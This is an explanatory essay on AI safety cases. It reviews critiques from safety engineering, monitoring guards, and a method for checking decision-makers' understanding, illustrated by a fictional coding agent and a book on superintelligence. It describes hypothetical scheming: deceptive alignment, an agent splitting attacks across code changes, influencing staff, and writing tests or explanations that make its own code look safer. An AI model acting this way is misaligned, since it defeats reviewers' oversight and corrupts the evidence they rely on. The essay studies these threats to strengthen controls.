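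A safety case should stop being valid when the system changes, as well as when something surprising happens. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component*, the fictional company RobotCorp ties its case to one version of an AI coding agent, with fixed permissions and surrounding software. If any of these changes, the agent may suggest code but not add it to the product until the agent passes the checks again. One of the researchers noticed that this rule misses changes in the agent's capability, since the agent may become more capable just by getting to know the company's code and reviewers, without any setting changing. An expiry date helps because it forces a review even if nobody has noticed a reason for one.

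### What AI safety cases leave out

Feakins, Habli and Morgan work in safety assurance, the field that developed safety cases, and they think AI researchers have borrowed the name without most of the method. Their main complaint is that AI researchers have mostly written about the moment of release, and argue that a finished model is safe because nobody has found anything wrong with it. In other industries, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and keep it up to date until they retire the system. Aircraft makers test whether an engine can withstand a bird strike, but an aircraft is safe mainly because of decisions its designers made years earlier.

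Wren's case has this fault because it doesn't cover whether the developer removed attack programs from the training data, or how quickly the developer could withdraw the model if an unexpected problem arose.

Feakins and colleagues also point out that AI researchers justify using safety cases by citing the record of safety cases in nuclear power and aviation. If the researchers leave out the methods behind that record, it no longer justifies their safety cases. This is a good objection to that argument, but a developer can have other reasons for writing a safety case, such as making its assumptions explicit.

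Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has similar worries but argues that safety cases have bad effects on how people think and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risks, gathered throughout development. Some of their criticism is now out of date, because OpenAI's proposals of September 2026 cover training, well before release.

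The top-level claim of their example safety case is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact in the setting where people use it. The case covers the danger that the model gives out information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the danger of *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing a different aim. For each danger, the developer must show sufficient control during development, at release and afterwards. To control the weapons danger, for instance, the developer filters the training data, checks users' identities at release and monitors the model's answers from then on.

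This is a template with no real results, and its evidence consists of entries such as an "X%" decrease in harmful answers. It also leaves the developer to complete the list of dangers, which ends in "etc", to choose between two definitions of deceptive alignment, and to specify the setting, which might be a transport network or a public service. Errors of judgement are most likely in these decisions.

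Several of the percentages would also measure only relative improvement, which cannot show whether the danger is "sufficiently controlled". That depends on how much danger remains and how much is acceptable. For example, if the earlier model gave 1,000 dangerous answers a day and filtering reduces them by 90%, the new model still gives 100 a day.

### Do methods from other industries fit AI?

Many AI researchers would reply that their field is too different for these methods. AI developers have to guard against people who try to misuse their systems, and perhaps against models that try to evade control, whereas bridge engineers face no such opponents. AI also has no equivalent of the physics that lets engineers predict a bridge's strength from tests on its steel.

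An adversary changes the calculations. A filter that fails on one phrasing in a million will seldom fail by accident, but an attacker who finds that phrasing can use it every time and publish it for others. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that safety and security have historically been separate fields with significantly different methods.

Engineers can describe an adversary by specifying the worst threat that a system must withstand. The designers of a nuclear plant choose the largest credible tsunami, and security specialists choose the most capable attacker, which they call the *design basis threat*. RobotCorp's safety case assumes an AI agent that writes code at least as well as the company's best reviewer, knows the entire review process and can split an attack across any number of changes, but cannot alter the software that checks its work. Reviewers can then plant attacks of this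 kind and count how many the checks catch. Choosing a strong enough attacker is hard because an AI model, unlike a tsunami, can study the defences, and a new model may find methods that nobody thought to include.

The lack of theory is the more serious problem, and the critics from safety engineering largely concede it. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the first five of their eight steps are hard because developers of general-purpose models don't know all the settings in which customers will use them. Steps 6 and 7 are hard because nobody understands in detail how a trained model works. Bloomfield and Rushby think AI testing needs theories that lead "from something measured to something useful", such as from a test score to a level of danger. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for AI.

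At least one of the methods that Feakins and colleagues recommend seems poorly suited to the risk of human extinction. British regulators require companies to reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The researchers suggest that this principle would help with extinction, where the severity seems infinite. But no cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm, so a developer that followed the rule literally could never stop reducing the risk.

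Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to depend less on understanding the model. Operators can keep a nuclear reactor safe by watching a few temperatures, pressures and flows, without following every event in its core. Similarly, a simple *guard*, a separate system that engineers can check thoroughly, could keep an AI system within a safe range. Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of such designs in the company and national frameworks they examined in 2025. Companies relied on testing and adjusting the model, which the pair compared to a fox guarding a henhouse. OpenAI has since said it relies on containment and monitoring during training.

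A guard works well when danger shows up in something simple to check. Software can block every outgoing connection from Wren without any information about how Wren works. A simple guard for Wren's answers is much harder to build, because an explanation of how to attack a network can look almost the same as an explanation of how to defend it.

The AI researchers' reply is therefore a stronger objection to borrowing numbers from other fields than to borrowing their questions. A developer can define a harm, draw a boundary or list hazards without a theory of neural networks, but needs one to predict what a model will do outside the range of its tests. Without that theory, the developer has to gather evidence outside the tested range or keep the model within it.

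### Which simplifications are true enough?

A developer can answer all these questions and still have a safety case that the person responsible doesn't understand. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component*, which Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and four colleagues published in August 2026, proposes adding three kinds of check to an existing safety case to address this problem.

The writers first list the simplifications in the case and ask whether each is true enough for the decision. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls a simplification a *felicitous falsehood* if it is untrue but improves understanding. A physicist can predict a planet's orbit very well by treating the planet as a single point, but nobody could use that model to land a spacecraft. If a simplification isn't true enough, the writers record it as a defeater.

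It also matters whether an error overstates or understates the danger. Wren's staff might assume that a novice follows every instruction perfectly. Real novices make mistakes, so this assumption exaggerates the danger and is probably acceptable in a safety case. But the staff's belief that 40 small problems represent real attacks makes Wren look safer than it is, so it becomes a defeater.

Next, the writers compare the case with knowledge from elsewhere, and have to explain anything surprising. A scheming AI agent resembles a disloyal employee, so the researchers compared RobotCorp's case with guidance on such employees from Britain's National Protective Security Authority. They found several dangers missing from the case, such as an agent influencing human staff or helping an outsider get into the company's systems. Wren's staff could compare their tasks with investigators' reports on real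 break-ins. If most of the attackers had started with a stolen password, the staff would have to explain why none of their tasks involved one.

The last check is on the person who makes the decision. She has to understand the decision itself, why she is taking it rather than an alternative, the system in its surroundings, and the safety argument. For each of these, she must show that she can:

- trace the reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion
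- explain it in her own words
- predict what would happen if something changed
- challenge it with plausible objections
- say how it would have to be revised.

A colleague could ask the executive in charge of Wren what would happen to the safety case if the service gave Wren access to the web. She should answer that the argument about outside networks would no longer hold. Other tests could have her explain the case without notes to someone who must then repeat it correctly, or look for an error that an expert has planted in it.

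The decision-maker doesn't have to master every detail. She may rely on a specialist if she says so and gives a good reason to trust that person. She also lists what she doesn't understand and marks whether her decision depends on each item. For example, she can ignore a test's internal design if only the result matters, but she isn't ready to decide if she doesn't know why the limit is 20%.

### The two trials

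The researchers tried the method on two very different arguments. For the first, a team of four spent 12 weeks playing safety specialists and decision-makers at RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people. The company wanted to use an AI agent based on Gemini 2.5, and the team hoped to build on Google DeepMind's published safety case.

That plan failed. Google DeepMind's safety case covered its own internal use under its own oversight, which a customer who buys the model doesn't get. RobotCorp also wanted to avoid losses above $10 million, while outside reviewers had assumed a $1 billion threshold for the original case. The team tested four simplifications from that case, and none was accurate enough.

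The team then restricted the agent to writing product code, and extended the system to include code review and physical limits on the robots. It also changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for further work on the controls, which was less risky. The researchers regard these changes as the main sign that the method is useful.

The team's definitions show how hard the first step is. RobotCorp's top-level claim is that the chance of unacceptable harm over the next three months is below 1 in 10,000, but the definition of that harm covers the products' whole lifetime, which could be many years. The definition includes any death and "more than one casualty", so a robot that crushes one worker's hand might not count. The team also did not derive the figure of 1 in 10,000. After working on the case, one member wrote that they did not understand the derivation at all,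 although the decision depended on it. A list of gaps can evidently reveal such problems.

The second trial used *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone and that governments should ban it by treaty. The team divided the argument into four claims:

- Developers can reach superintelligence with current techniques.
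- Such a system would not share the goal of human survival.
- It would overpower human control.
- Nobody would get a second chance.

The team then noticed that a government deciding whether to sign also needs reason to believe that a treaty is the best remedy and that the world needs it now. The team thought the book argued for these two claims far less fully.

One simplification in the book's argument is that AI abilities grow with computing power and data. The team judged this true enough of the past but was less sure it would hold all the way to superintelligence. The team also accepted that developers should think of models trained by reinforcement learning as seeking power. Researchers disagree about that, and calling it "true enough" does not resolve the disagreement.

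The two trials used very different evidence. An engineer can measure how many planted faults RobotCorp's reviewers catch. The book has to rely on theory, analogy and experiments with weaker systems, because no superintelligence exists to measure. The researchers conclude that people can judge the quality of such an argument but cannot check it against experience.

Neither trial evaluated the tests of understanding, which are the most original part of the method. The researchers acknowledge that they designed tests for RobotCorp but did not try them on decision-makers, and they ran out of time to write any for the book. Nobody therefore knows whether the tests can distinguish executives who understand a case from those who have prepared well, or whether those who pass make better decisions. Some of the proposed tests would also let decision-makers mark their own answers.

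The evidence for the rest is limited too. Bloomfield developed the method and helped to write up the trial, and no second team used ordinary methods for comparison. The RobotCorp team also began with a list of known faults in Google DeepMind's case, from the outside review that Barrett had led. Developers can also understand an assumption and still be wrong. Boeing's engineers could probably have explained their assumption about pilots very clearly, but it was false.

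### Safety documents drafted by AI

In the past, a good safety case was some evidence that its writers understood the system, because they could hardly have written it otherwise. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component* warns that this no longer holds, because an AI model can draft a document that seems coherent even though no person has understood the argument. Companies under pressure to release quickly also have less time to notice when this happens.

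If Wren's staff gave a language model their test results and asked for a safety case, they would probably get consistent terms, tidy sub-claims and a confident explanation of why 20% is a suitable limit. That explanation might be right, but staff who had never thought about the limit would have no way to tell, and a reviewer who checked only for consistency would find nothing wrong.

AI drafting also has advantages. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2025 that language models could greatly help to put claims into formal language, and that developers should automate more because safety cases need frequent updates. This advice is compatible with the later warning if people still make the judgements themselves. An engineer can compare a reworded claim with the original in a minute, but she may lack the knowledge to decide whether 40 tasks represent real attacks. The researchers' tests include defending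 the case without AI assistance and finding the flaw in a plausible piece of AI writing.

The danger is greater when the model under assessment helps to produce the evidence about itself. RobotCorp's coding agent writes tests, comments and descriptions of its changes, all of which could make its code look safer. The company's draft case therefore has several rules:

- Nothing the agent writes counts as evidence until someone has established it independently.
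- Checking software that the agent helped to build does not count as an independent check.
- Reviewers of safety-relevant code do not see the agent's explanation on their first reading.
- The agent has no access to the safety case, and software enforces this.

These rules are still plans. The team admits that the last one is only a policy so far, and that the agent's description of a change could steer a reviewer's attention even without a full explanation. It proposes an experiment to compare how many faults reviewers catch with and without the agent's explanations. Wren's developer could run a similar experiment on safety cases by planting the same errors in a version written by its staff and a version written by AI, then counting how many the reviewers find in each.
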